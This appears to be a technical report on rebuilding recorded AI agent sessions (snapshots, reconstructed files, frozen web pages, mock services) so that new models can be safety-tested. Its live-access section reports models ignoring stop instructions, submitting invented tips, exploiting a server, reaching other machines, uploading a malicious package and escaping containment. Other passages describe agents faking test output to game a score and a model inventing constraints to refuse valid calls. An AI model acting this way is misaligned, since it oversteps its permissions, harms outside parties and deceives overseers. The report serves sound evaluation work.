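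On average, 64.4% of the test items survived. The share ranged from 18% for the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Linux tasks to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Windows tasks. It would probably be lower for real sessions, because these were clean benchmark environments with a ten-second wait after each action for the screen to settle. Bang and colleagues also left out tasks that needed a proxy server or Google Drive.

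If a sequence succeeds with probability r on each independent run, it passes three runs with probability r³. The filter therefore drops about 27% of sequences that work nine times in ten, and keeps about one in eight of those that work half the time. More runs would remove more of the unreliable sequences, but also more of the nearly reliable ones.

The losses aren't random either. A sequence is more likely to fail on repetition if it depends on the time, the network, other people, or programs running in parallel. In many of those sessions, an agent can do harm outside its sandbox. Starting from successful trajectories also removes every session in which the agent failed, which may well include sessions where it deleted the wrong folder. This biases estimates of misbehaviour rates, a separate problem that also affects evaluators who use only sessions with saved state.

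Passing the filter doesn't show that the state is right, because the checker tests only the task's result. In the AppWorld experiment described earlier, rebuilt sessions with different database rows received the same verdict.

Comparing end states can be stricter than using a task checker and still tolerate harmless variation. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, generate training data by having a model carry out a task from a restored starting state. If the task changes data, they accept the run if its end state matches that of an earlier execution, ignoring volatile fields irrelevant to the task. An evaluator could compare re-executed sessions the same way, so as not to drop one over a new timestamp. But someone has to decide which fields are irrelevant, and the candidate may later read a field the evaluator thought was irrelevant, such as a password-reset code.

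The software that restores snapshots can also exclude sessions, including some that matter for safety. For security reasons, Inspect will not restore a snapshot if the saved folders contain a setuid file, a program that runs with its owner's permissions instead of the user's. An agent trying to gain administrator access might create such a file, and the evaluator could not then resume that session.

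### What goes wrong after a restore

A good copy can still behave differently from the original because the world around it has changed. Most snapshot systems were designed for restoring within seconds or minutes of saving, so their designers could ignore some of these changes.

**The clock jumps.** A restored program that reads the current date gets the date of the replay, unless the evaluator has changed the clock. The due-date test may then pass, although it failed in the prefix. Programs that measure elapsed time may also treat a login or cached file as expired. Setting the clock back to the session's date fixes this but can break secure connections to live servers, whose newer certificates aren't yet valid on that date.

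A program restored from memory may try to use a connection that the server closed long ago. Dong and colleagues found that copied processes could fail because of half-open connections and locks held by threads that no longer existed. They moved the agent's connections to the language model into a separate process, outside the snapshot. Systems that copy only files avoid that problem, but the evaluator has to restart any database or web server before the candidate takes over. Otherwise the candidate's first query returns an error, which may itself cause misbehaviour.

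**Credentials have expired.** When *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a new branch from a saved session, it drops expired, revoked and limited-use permissions. *ACRFence* (2026) warns the agent before it reuses a credential that the earlier run has already used up. Both measures make sense for an agent resuming its work, but in a safety replay the candidate would have less access than the original agent had, or would receive a warning that reveals that the session was restored. A dummy token that a stand-in service accepts keeps the apparent permissions intact without giving real access.

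A memory snapshot includes the state of each program's random-number generator, so every run from that snapshot may begin with the same "random" values. This helps if the evaluator wants identical tool outputs, but two runs that share a mock service might both try to create a record with the same identifier. Re-execution tends to produce different values, as in the AppWorld sessions. The rebuilt database can then contain an order number that differs from the one in the prefix, so the candidate looks up the old number and finds nothing.

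**Package servers may now supply different versions.** Dong and colleagues count package downloads among the operations that an agent can repeat after a restore. That is reasonable a few seconds later, but after three months the latest version of the date library may lack the change that fixed the test.

A snapshot taken after call 5 avoids the package problem, since the library is already on disk. The evaluator only has to set the clock before the candidate runs the test again. Re-execution from the start needs the original date for call 2 and the original package for call 5. A version number in the log helps if the registry still offers that version, but the library may depend on other packages whose versions have changed. It is safer to save the downloaded packages during the original session and install from that copy. Inspect wouldn't preserve them by default, because it always leaves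 out folders named .cache, where pip, Python's package installer, normally keeps its downloads on Linux.

Running the test also leaves files behind, which can influence later steps. Dong and colleagues mention compiled files, test caches and temporary files. DeltaBox can take a snapshot before a test and restore it afterwards, keeping only the result. An evaluator shouldn't do this for the recorded call 2, because the original agent continued with those files in place.

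### How often to save, and how much

If every replay begins at a user message, as in deployment simulation, one snapshot per user message is enough. Starting a replay in the middle of an agent's turn requires more snapshots, unless the evaluator re-executes the tool calls between the last snapshot and the starting point.

Memory accounts for most of the storage. Wu and colleagues cite a baseline of about 185 MB of memory for an agent's software. Copying all of it after each of 46 calls would take about 8.5 GB per session, or 8,500 TB for a million sessions. In Dong and colleagues' coding tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of process memory. At that rate, storing only the changes would reduce the total to about 1.2 GB per session. These figures leave out large programs the agent starts, which can push memory use above 4 GB.

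Many of those snapshots are unnecessary, because more than 75% of the turns that Wu and colleagues examined changed nothing that a later restore would need. Those turns are hard to identify from the tool calls alone, because 60% of the calls in their data were shell commands, and the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. Crab therefore monitors the operating system for changes to files and processes, then saves the files, the memory, both or neither. For safety replay, a sensible default is to save files whenever they change and memory only when the agent has left a program running.

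Privacy is a stronger argument for saving less. A transcript contains what the agent read, while a copy of the machine also contains everything the agent never opened, such as other customers' invoices and private keys. Williams and colleagues could remove identifying details from chat text, but nobody can reliably edit names out of a memory image without breaking the programs in it. Inspect encrypts its standard incremental backups, but its alternative archive format stores users' files as plain text. A developer can reduce the privacy risk by saving only the project folder, replacing tokens with dummies and deleting the copies after a fixed period.

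A developer also needs enough control over the machine. Restoring with CRIU requires elevated privileges, and DeltaBox needs an addition to the operating system's kernel. A developer can manage this in their own cloud sandboxes, but it is much harder on a customer's laptop. TimeTravelContainer may make it easier because it needs no special privileges and runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, but the customer would still have to agree to the copying.

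The developer has to make these choices before anyone knows which sessions will be useful. Agent software often deletes the container when the task ends, and on a permanent machine, later work overwrites the files. The candidate model may not exist yet, and nobody can tell which files it will try to open that the original agent didn't. If a monitor takes its first snapshot only after it flags suspicious behaviour, the agent may already have deleted something.

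Existing tools often have the wrong defaults for replay. Inspect takes a snapshot every 500,000 tokens, so a short session may end without one. It also deletes all snapshots once an evaluation finishes successfully, because they are meant for crash recovery. A developer preparing for replay could instead choose a random share of sessions at the start, take snapshots throughout them, and keep those snapshots whether or not anything went wrong. For the remaining sessions, it could keep snapshots for a few days and then delete them unless a monitor or a user had reported a problem. That would preserve the state before a rare incident, but the developer would need to analyse the reported sessions separately from the random sample.

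## Inferring lost files and software from the transcript

If nobody saved the machine's state, an evaluator has to reconstruct it from the transcript. In the billing session, call 1 returned the configuration file, and the failure report from call 2 contains a few lines of the test. The evaluator can copy these into a fresh sandbox but has to infer or invent the rest.

Shi and colleagues built Trace2Eval to turn recorded coding sessions into benchmark tasks this way. It rebuilds the files and installed software as they stood before the agent's first action. The candidate receives the user's request and the rebuilt machine, but not the recorded transcript. A safety replay that keeps a prefix of the transcript needs a more accurate reconstruction, because the candidate can compare the files on disk with their contents as shown earlier in its conversation.

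### How much of a workspace a transcript contains

In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt workspaces from public agent trajectories to produce training environments. Their program goes through the recorded reads, writes and edits in order and gives each file the earliest contents that the trajectory shows. For command-line tasks, this recovered an average of only 2.9 files per session, partly because the program leaves out files that the agent created. A language model then added whatever else the task seemed to need, which raised the average to 22.4. For sessions in existing software repositories, the average was 5.6 files before this step and 37.9 after.

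A judge model then checked whether each workspace contained enough for a capable agent to attempt the task. The share that passed rose from 40.2% to 93.5% for command-line tasks and from 20.1% to 77.1% for repositories. But a workspace can pass this check even if most of its files are invented, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover project-specific content that never appeared in the trajectory.

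The model can also add too much. In 8 of 30 completed workspaces inspected by hand, it had added substantial files or code that the task didn't need, which might make a candidate suspicious. Leaving the gaps unfilled is also a problem, because a model working in the partial workspaces often repaired missing files or settings before starting on the task, as a model also seems to have done in the partly restored sessions described earlier.

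Wu and colleagues found that combining several sessions on the same project gave richer workspaces than any single session could. A developer whose users return to the same code every day could do this too, but would have to keep track of dates, since files may have changed between sessions.

### Restoring and completing the files

Trace2Eval divides the work among four agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6. The restorer agent collects all the file contents in the transcript, including text that the user pasted in. If the recorded agent later changed a file, the restorer keeps the earlier version. It leaves out files that the recorded agent created or downloaded, because they would reveal part of the solution.

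The restorer also lists what is missing, including files that appear only in part and files that never appear but must have existed. For example, if the invoice code imports a module called tax_rates, the workspace needs a file with that name. Files that seem irrelevant to the task can remain as empty placeholders.

The mocker agent fills in one file at a time and may not change any of the others. It must keep all observed text exactly as it was. If f_obs is the observed text of a file and O is the set of positions it occupies, the completed file f̂ has to satisfy

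f̂ restricted to O = f_obs

Suppose the recorded agent printed lines 1 to 40 of a 200-line invoice module. The mocker keeps those 40 lines and writes the other 160 based on the request, the imports and how other files call the module. The invented lines may fit the visible code, but the real ones could have contained a second date bug or a hard-coded password.

The fetcher agent downloads public material, such as datasets and model weights, after checking the source, name and version against the transcript. It handles files from the same source together so that their versions match. If the user had modified a public file, the mocker reconstructs it, because the public version would differ from the one used in the session. Essential private data that no agent can obtain stays on the list as a gap.

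Finally, the validator agent compares the list with the files on disk and checks that imports and configuration references work. It also records which text came from the transcript and which another agent inferred. Human reviewers can then report missing files for another agent to add. A safety evaluator should keep the validator's record, because a candidate's suspicious action is weaker evidence if it was a response to inferred text.

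### Working out which software was already installed

A transcript rarely lists the installed packages, but the order of the calls is evidence of when each one was present. If the recorded agent used a package successfully before any call installed it, the package was there at the start. If the first evidence of a package is its installation at step t, the rebuilt machine should not have it until that step.

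In the billing session, the test in call 2 uses the date library, so some version of it was already present. Call 5 installs a newer one. The rebuilt machine should therefore start with the old version and have the new one only after call 5. When pip upgrades a package, it normally prints the version it removes, so the output of call 5 may show which version call 2 used. If that line is missing, the evaluator has to look for a version that reproduces the failure report.

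If pip reports that a requirement is already satisfied, the package was present before the command ran. A package that the recorded agent neither used nor installed may not appear in the transcript, but the candidate could still try to use it.

Trace2Eval keeps two containers while it works through the calls. The first represents the machine at the current point in the session, and the second is the best estimate of the machine at the start. If call 2 fails because the date library is missing, the recovery agent adds the library to both containers. The upgrade in call 5 changes only the first container. The next round begins from the improved estimate.

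### The replay loop

Shi and colleagues test and repair the reconstruction in a loop:

1. A launcher agent builds the estimated starting machine, starts it with a working copy of the files, and repairs any errors that prevent it from starting.
2. The system runs the recorded tool calls in order, translating file paths where the files have moved.
3. A judge model compares each new output with the recorded one and gives call t an agreement score mₜ between 0 and 1. Identical outputs get 1.
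4. The system averages these scores.
5. Recovery agents repair the files or packages responsible for low-scoring calls, and the loop starts again.

The loop typically stops after at most three attempts, and people then check the result. The average in step 4 is the replay score:

replay score = (1/|I|) × Σ mₜ, summed over all t in I

Here I is the set of calls for which the judge compared two outputs, and |I| is the number of calls in that set. A call without a comparison doesn't affect the average, so an evaluator should report |I| with the score.

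Partial credit makes sense because a strict comparison rejects many good reconstructions. When Liu and Lu replayed their 71 AppWorld sessions with the settings they had reconstructed, only 42 passed a check that included identical printed output. In 25 of the 29 rejected sessions, the first mismatch was in the expiry information of a login token. Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code in those 25 sessions, and 24 ended with the recorded database changes and the recorded verdict. A lenient judge would have been right to accept those 24 as reconstructions of the final state. The mismatch could still matter in a replay, because a live agent could react to the different text.

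### How well the reconstructions scored

Shi and colleagues assessed files and environments on two separate calibration sets.

| Measure | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers accepted the rebuilt files | 38 of 46 | 82.6% |
| The system rebuilt the environment and scored it | 132 of 143 | 92.3% |
| Mean replay score | 132 | 0.9175 |
| Replay score of 0.8 or above | 119 of 132 | 90.2% |

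Of 100 sessions in the first set, 57 needed files, but the acceptance rate covers only the 46 that reviewers could assess. The rate for all 57 could be anywhere from 67% to 86%, depending on how many of the other 11 would be accepted. In the second set, ten sessions needed an unsupported platform or hardware, and one assessment was incomplete. If these 11 sessions count as failures, 83% of the 143 sessions reached a replay score of 0.8.

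The repairs seem to have helped. Among sessions scored both before and after replay-guided repair, the mean rose from 0.8192 to 0.9175. Shi and colleagues also compared three versions of the method on a smaller group of sessions, which they sorted by replay score after startup repair alone:

| Score after startup repair | One build attempt | With startup repair | With full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
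| Hard: below 0.70 | 0.0750 | 0.5303 | 0.8209 |
| Medium: 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.0000 | 0.8461 | 0.9165 |
| Easy: 0.95 or above | 0.0000 | 0.9874 | 0.9320 |

A single attempt was almost useless because a failed build counts as zero. Full recovery also infers packages and uses replay to guide repairs. It helped most in the hard cases but lowered the average in the easy ones, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that further repair can do damage.

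Regression to the mean may explain part of both changes. Shi and colleagues used the startup-repair scores to form the groups, so sessions that scored unusually high or low by chance would tend to move back towards the average when rebuilt. The columns also cover slightly different sets of sessions, with 29 scores after startup repair and 26 after full recovery. An evaluator can keep the best-scoring version of each session, even if it isn't the last one.

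### What a high replay score proves

Suppose a longer version of the billing session has 100 tool calls, and the rebuilt machine returns exactly the right output for 99 of them. The remaining call prints the name of the connected database. The recorded output was "billing-production", but the rebuilt machine prints "billing-test". If the judge gives that call 0 and the others 1, the replay score is

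(99 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 100 = 0.99

A judge that gives half credit for similar-looking names would raise the score to 0.995. But if the candidate checks the database name and then deletes some old invoices, the evaluator can't interpret the deletion. It may be a reasonable way to clean up a test database, and the same candidate might have left the production database alone.

Now suppose another reconstruction gets the database name right but has slightly different timestamps in every output. Each call scores 0.95, so the replay score is only 0.95, yet this reconstruction is much better for this safety test. A session of 46 calls can score 0.9175 with three completely wrong outputs, and 0.8 with nine. The evaluator therefore has to check the low-scoring calls as well as the average.

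The judge is another source of error. Claude Opus 4.6 both repairs the reconstructions and scores them, so it may miss the same mistake twice. Shi and colleagues compared a different judge, which grades finished programs, with two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.14, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.34. Comparing two tool outputs is easier than grading programs, so the replay judge is probably more reliable. An evaluator can reduce the risk by using ordinary code to compare details that must match exactly, such as database names and file permissions.

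An even more serious limitation of any check against the log is that the score covers only the recorded calls. The replay score could be 1 whether the candidate would find a realistic file of access tokens, an empty placeholder or no file at all.

Repairing the low-scoring calls doesn't necessarily fix this, because the recovery agents work from the same outputs that the judge later uses. If the agents can't reproduce the failing test in call 2, they could replace the test program with a script that prints the recorded failure report, and the call would get a perfect score. The test would then keep failing even after the candidate had fixed the bug, and the replay score wouldn't reveal the problem. Shi and colleagues don't report such a case, and their human checks might catch one.

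An evaluator could hide some recorded outputs from the recovery agents, much as machine learning researchers hold out test data. If a reconstruction scores 0.95 on the calls the agents saw and 0.6 on the hidden ones, the lower score better indicates how accurately it will respond to new calls. Even that score may be too optimistic, since the hidden calls come from the same agent working on the same problem. A developer who has snapshots of some sessions can run a better test by rebuilding those environments from the transcripts alone and comparing the results with the snapshots.

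Human review helps but doesn't catch every missing file. Shi and colleagues report that some of their task packages still lacked core files after people had checked them, which could prevent the candidate from doing the work.

### TerminalWorld and the exit code

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt environments from recordings that people had made of their own terminal sessions and shared online. A language model first turns each recording into a clean script, leaving out typing errors and failed attempts. An agent then builds a container, runs the script and repairs the container until the script finishes with exit code 0, the usual signal that a program has succeeded. Each environment took about 1.7 builds on average.

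This test is weaker than the replay score because a script can finish successfully and still print something different from the recording. It would also be misleading for the billing session, where call 2 is supposed to fail. A failing test normally returns a non-zero exit code, so the repair agent would treat the user's bug as a fault in the environment and try to remove it. However, Chu and colleagues prohibit fake programs and stubs, which would rule out the script that only prints a failure report.

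Their results also show that when agents solved these tasks, the median overlap between their commands and those in the reference script was only 21.4%, even ignoring flags and arguments. The agents therefore mostly used commands that the script had never tested in the rebuilt environment, although two agents' commands might overlap more than an agent's and a person's.

### The sessions that cannot be rebuilt

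Trace2Eval began with about 20,000 anonymised sessions from June and July 2026 and ended with 129 tasks. Most of that reduction was unrelated to missing state. Shi and colleagues identified 14,603 coding sessions and chose 300 that matched the overall mix of tasks, settings, technical fields and user roles. They then applied admission rules to the 300 while trying to preserve that mix. A model voted five times on each session, and people decided the close cases.

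The rules exclude sessions for several reasons:

- The request is a fragment whose context nobody can recover, or it duplicates another task.
- The work is too easy to distinguish between models, such as a trivial edit.
- The task needs private inputs that are missing from the transcript.
- The task depends on an authenticated service, a remote system or an internal platform that the evaluator can't reproduce.

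Like the filters on re-executed sessions, the last two rules remove many of the sessions in which an agent could do harm outside its sandbox. They would probably remove the billing session if the reviewers considered the issue tracker or the push essential to the task.

Other projects make similar choices. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced 76,155 sessions with the OpenClaw agent to 281 tasks. It replaced private services with prepared data where possible and rejected the other tasks that depended on them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) kept only sessions that a new agent could redo from the starting environment, without outside web pages or APIs. Chu and colleagues reduced 80,870 recordings to 1,530 tasks. Their first filter removed recordings with exposed credentials or destructive commands, such as deleting everything in a folder, though a safety evaluator would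 particularly want to keep those recordings.

Even if the remaining sessions match ordinary traffic, they can give a biased estimate of misbehaviour. Lv and colleagues' final tasks closely match the original sessions in task type, number of user turns, available tools and number of tool calls, but none of these measures shows whether the agent had access to a live account.

Trace2Eval's scores don't measure safety. Its judges grade the finished program on 11 qualities, such as whether it runs, whether the code is readable and whether the interface is easy to use. The closest they come to measuring safety is checking that the program's data come from a real source. An agent could find an access token, use it without permission and still get full marks for a working program. To use these reconstructions in a safety test, an evaluator would have to grade the agent's actions as well as its finished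 work. The evaluator would also have to find a way to imitate the remote services that Trace2Eval's admission rules exclude.

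## Standing in for web pages and remote services

Trace2Eval excludes sessions that depend on remote services it can't reproduce, but a safety evaluator has good reason to include them. In the billing session, four of the six calls reach remote services: the documentation lookup, the issue tracker search, the package installation and the push. Those services will probably still be running when the candidate model is tested, so the evaluator could leave the connection open. However, the candidate could then do real damage, and many responses will have changed since the session. Williams and colleagues call this a dilemma because the alternative, rebuilding the exact external state, can be infeasible.

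### What happened when tests had live access

In October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In another run, a Claude model submitted a police tip containing invented information, which was flagged as spam and went no further. After a university-hosted scientific analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in a script and used it to run commands on the server.

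Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. The university case is especially relevant to replay because it began with a failed tool call. Replaying a months-old session against live services would produce many such failures, because tokens expire and pages move.

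Something similar may already have happened in a replay. To test a new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal deployment environments in which a model had taken misaligned actions. In one case, the model found that a previously live resource was missing. It then logged in to other live machines in its owner's part of the cluster, and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI judged the incident low-severity. If the resource had disappeared between the original session and the replay, the imperfect reconstruction helped cause the behaviour, and the live connection let the model reach real machines.

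An environment that is supposed to be isolated but isn't may be even more dangerous, because a model that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers an earlier set of incidents, in evaluations that an outside partner built for Anthropic. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day its review found transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet.

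*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's policy of training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it restricts what the models can reach. Sandboxes limit the models' privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The policy concerns training, but OpenAI also considers live access unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

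OpenAI's models instead use cached and indexed web content, which the company calls an offline world. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model got out of the first version on 20 September through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into machine addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October to strengthen the containment. A replay environment therefore needs its own DNS and web pages. If it has no stand-in for a request, it should refuse the request rather than pass it on to the real internet.

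### Three ways to freeze the web

An evaluator can freeze web content by recording network traffic, archiving pages or keeping a fixed search index.

A proxy (a program between the agent and the network) can record the original session's traffic. It stores each request, including the address, headers and any data the agent sent, along with the server's response. In the replay, the proxy compares each new request with the stored ones and returns the matching response. This works for web pages and for calls to a service's programming interface (API), and the responses are exactly what the original agent's software received. But someone has to install the proxy before the original session begins.

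The proxy also has to handle encrypted connections, because browsers block a page if something other than the real site responds. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment, built for Chrome's AI agent, that solves this problem. When the agent opens a real address such as www.youtube.com, the sandbox diverts the connection to a local proxy. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) explains that the proxy issues a certificate for each request, signed by an authority that Google had installed as trusted in the test browser. The same method would work for serving recorded pages.

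**Archived pages.** A crawler downloads a page with its images, style sheets and scripts, then does the same for linked pages up to a chosen depth. It stores each file under its address and download date. The evaluator can run a crawler soon after the session, or look in a public web archive for a copy from around the same date. In the billing session, the first agent opened one page of the date library's documentation. A crawl of the whole documentation site would also save the list of changes between versions, which a candidate might well open next.

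A **fixed search index** lets the candidate run searches that didn't occur in the original session. The evaluator stores a set of documents and an index of which words appear in which documents, keeps both unchanged, and runs each new query on them. The results may still differ from the recorded ones, because a commercial search engine ranks pages by its own rules and covers many more of them.

Some real sessions already use an index of this kind. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting, meant for organisations with strict data rules, that has ChatGPT search OpenAI's indexed and cached content instead of the live web. A developer who had saved the index from the day of such a session could reproduce its search tool almost exactly.

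All three methods have trouble with pages that depend on programs or on the identity of the visitor:

| Difficulty | Recorded traffic | Archived pages | Fixed search index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | A request with a new timestamp or random number matches nothing | A script may ask for data that the crawler never fetched | Typically returns text, so no scripts run |
| Logins | Covers what the first agent saw, including private data | Usually holds the logged-out version | Usually covers public pages only |
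| Personalised results | Holds the original user's results, for the original requests | Holds whatever the site showed the crawler | Gives every user the same results |
| Pages the first agent never opened | Missing | Present if the crawler reached them | Present if indexed, perhaps only as text |

Some script failures are easy to repair. If a page adds the current time to every request, the proxy can ignore that part of the address when it looks for a match, or the evaluator can set the browser's clock to the recorded time. But a proxy that ignores too much can return the wrong response. For example, it might ignore the page number in a search address, and the candidate would get the first page of results again when it asked for the second.

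### How much a frozen copy covers

An archive that lacks only a few files can still have many incomplete pages, because a modern page consists of many files. Suppose a page loads 40 files and the archive holds each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the page is complete is 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45. Many missing files, such as decorative images or advertising scripts, won't matter, but a menu may not open if its script is missing. An evaluator should therefore count the pages on which the agent can do what it needs to do, because the share of stored files overstates how well the archive works.

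The web agent described earlier rarely returned to its original actions after one forced change. An agent that diverges from a recorded browsing session would therefore probably request a page missing from the recording within a few steps. A crawl of the same sites might supply the pages it requests for longer.

Coverage also depends on the candidate, so an evaluator has to measure it for each new model. The evaluator can run the candidate on a sample of sessions and count how many include a request that the frozen copy can't answer. The count should be per session, because one missing page early on can affect everything that follows. Running the original model on the same sample is also useful. If it hits missing pages almost as often, the archive is too small. If only the candidate does, the two models probably browse differently, and results from the fully covered sessions would leave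 out much of the candidate's new behaviour.

Generating the websites avoids the problem of missing pages. Google's test environment contains thousands of synthetic sites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. As Mediasat describes the process, a person defines the scenarios to test and an AI agent drafts a specification. For a shop, the specification might include filters, promotional codes and a checkout with several steps. Another agent writes the site's code, and others test it, checking for example that forms reject invalid input and that the code runs without errors. The shopping cart keeps its contents from page to page, and every test starts from the same clean state.

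A generated site works better for a test that starts from scratch than for one that continues a recorded session. If the prefix contains a product's name, price and delivery date, a newly invented shop won't have that product. The evaluator would have to put everything the first agent saw into the site before the replay, and the builder could invent only the rest. The site would then contain a mix of observed and inferred content, much like the rebuilt workspaces in the previous section.

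### What a mock service has to remember

Frozen content can't reflect side effects. If the candidate posts a comment and then reloads the page, a stored copy won't include the comment. A mock service can include it because it is a program with its own data, which the candidate's calls can change.

The mock issue tracker for call 4 needs more than the issues that the first agent's search returned. It also needs comments, labels, user names, permissions and the number that the next issue will get. If the recorded search returned only issue 412, the tracker probably held several hundred others, so a candidate that asks for issue 411 should probably get a result. The log contains nothing about issue 411, so the evaluator has to invent it or accept a "not found" reply that the real service might never have given.

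The basic requirement for writes is read-after-write consistency, which means that a read returns what an earlier write stored. In the earlier notation, let w be a call that sets record k to the value v. Then

s′ = T(s, w; ξ)

O(s′, read k; ξ′) = v

until another write changes k. The requirement sounds simple, but one write usually changes the answers to many reads. If the candidate comments on issue 412, the comment has to appear in the thread under the right user name. The comment count goes up by one, the issue moves to the top of the list of recent activity, and a search for a word in the comment should now find it. Some real services update their search results a little later than the page itself, so a very careful mock would copy that delay too.

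The pushed branch in call 6 is easier to handle in one respect, because Git can use a folder on the same machine as a remote repository. The evaluator creates this folder, fills it with the branches as they stood at the time of the session, and redirects the repository's address to it. The push then runs on real Git, so a second push of the same commit gets the usual reply that everything is up to date, and a push that conflicts with newer work is rejected.

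The hosting site around the repository still needs a mock. After the push, the candidate might list the branches through the site's API, or open a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change. The mock has to read the folder that Git wrote to. Otherwise the push succeeds but the next call fails because the mock can't find the branch. If the real project runs automated builds, the mock should show a build as pending, then report a result, which it can get by running the project's tests on the pushed code. A mock that always reported success would be easier to build, but it would give the candidate false evidence that its change works.

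Permissions matter more than any of this for a safety test. Many projects block direct pushes to the main branch, but the folder on the evaluator's machine will accept them unless someone configures it not to. A push that would be blocked in the real project would then succeed in the test. The attempt is informative either way, but the evaluator wouldn't learn whether the candidate would respond to a refusal by asking the user for help or by looking for a way around the block.

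### Errors, limits and delays

Real services often refuse requests, and agents react to the exact reply. On the web, a numeric code gives the general reason. Code 401 means that the service doesn't accept the credentials, 403 that the user lacks permission, 404 that the page or record doesn't exist, and 429 that the user has sent too many requests. A mock that returns 404 for every problem would make a permissions problem look like a missing file. Some services, however, deliberately return 404 when the user lacks permission, so that outsiders can't find out which private projects exist. The evaluator therefore has to copy the replies of the particular service.

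To imitate a rate limit, the mock counts the requests in each period and refuses any above the limit, usually with a waiting time in the reply. A candidate may wait, give up, or switch to another user's token. The last is a serious violation that a mock without limits would rarely provoke, but a limit much stricter than the real one will provoke it more often than real use would. Claude's reaction to the university tool's error shows why a limit that is too loose or too strict can distort the measured rate of violations.

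Delays are easier to imitate because the timestamps in the log show roughly how long each recorded call took. The mock can wait for a similar time, or the evaluator can run it at full speed and adjust the clock, which saves time over thousands of sessions. Timeouts need more care because a real service may carry out a request and then fail to reply in time, so an agent that tries again creates a second comment or makes a second payment. The mock must store the write before it returns the error so that the candidate can make this mistake in a test.

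### Writing mock services automatically in MCP-Persona

Writing all this by hand for every service would take a great deal of work. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, had language models write the mock services as Python programs. Their benchmark tests agents on personal apps such as Slack, Instagram, Notion and Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. These apps are hard to test on directly because every call depends on somebody's account. Wang and colleagues set up test accounts on 12 of the apps' tool servers and built each mock in stages:

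1. People write valid calls for each tool and run them on the real service, recording the responses.
2. A language model changes these calls to make them invalid, and the system runs them too. The changes cover wrong data types, missing fields, numbers out of range, and arguments that contradict each other.
3. A second language model checks whether each failed call returned a proper error message or broke in some unexpected way, and the system keeps only verified calls.
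4. A language model reads the tool's input format and the recorded calls, then writes a program that behaves the same way.
5. Another generated program stores the app's data and gives all the tools a common way to read and change them.

The program for each tool is a function

f: (C, x) → (C′, y)

where C is the stored data before the call, x the call, C′ the data afterwards, and y the response. It combines the functions T and O from the earlier notation but has no term for runtime inputs such as the clock. The data form a tree that usually starts from a user. In Lark, for example, a user has calendars and each calendar has events. Each entry has an identifier, so a call that adds an event can first check whether the calendar exists. Because all the tools share one tree, an event that one tool creates is there when another tool lists the calendar, and read-after-write consistency follows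 from the design.

The language model writes the program, and the program answers the candidate's calls. The same call on the same data will normally give the same answer, and people can read the code to find out why. However, somebody first has to run the tools on the real service. This is much safer than connecting the candidate to it, because the evaluator chooses the calls and the test account contains nothing valuable. For the billing session, the evaluator could create an empty project on the same hosting site and record what happens when a user without the right permission pushes to its main branch. The four kinds of error in step 2 don't include permissions, rate limits or outages, so a safety evaluator would have to add them.

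### How closely the mocks matched the real tools

Wang and colleagues compared their mocks with the real service on 50 recorded interactions, 25 successful and 25 failed, covering all 14 Lark tools. A mock can fail such a test because its code is wrong or because its data lack something, such as a particular user, that the real account had. To test only the code, they inferred the state that must have existed just before each recorded interaction and loaded it into the mock. For example, if a real call added an event to a calendar, that calendar must have existed, so the mock's data must include a calendar with the same identifier.

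For comparison, they built a baseline from the tools' documentation alone.

| Measure | Documentation only | Recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful real calls that also succeeded in the mock | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Failed real calls that also failed in the mock | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Agreement on success or failure | 58.0% | 94.0% |
| F1 score | 53.3 | 93.8 |
| Similarity of responses (TF-IDF, based on shared words) | 0.21 | 0.74 |

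The baseline was barely better than guessing. It refused 13 valid calls because, according to Wang and colleagues, the language model had made up constraints, and it often returned generic error messages where the real service has specific codes. For a safety test, the eight invalid calls it accepted may be worse. Wang and colleagues describe weaker agents that put a colleague's phone number where Lark needs an internal user ID. The real service rejects this, but a lenient mock might send a message or schedule a meeting, and the evaluator would record a side effect that could never have happened.

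The 94% figure is good, but it is based on only 50 cases, all from one app. With 47 agreements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. The figure is also for single calls. If errors were independent, a session with two calls to the service would have no errors 88% of the time, and a session with ten calls only 54%. Agreement on success or failure also doesn't guarantee the right content, as the similarity of 0.74 suggests.

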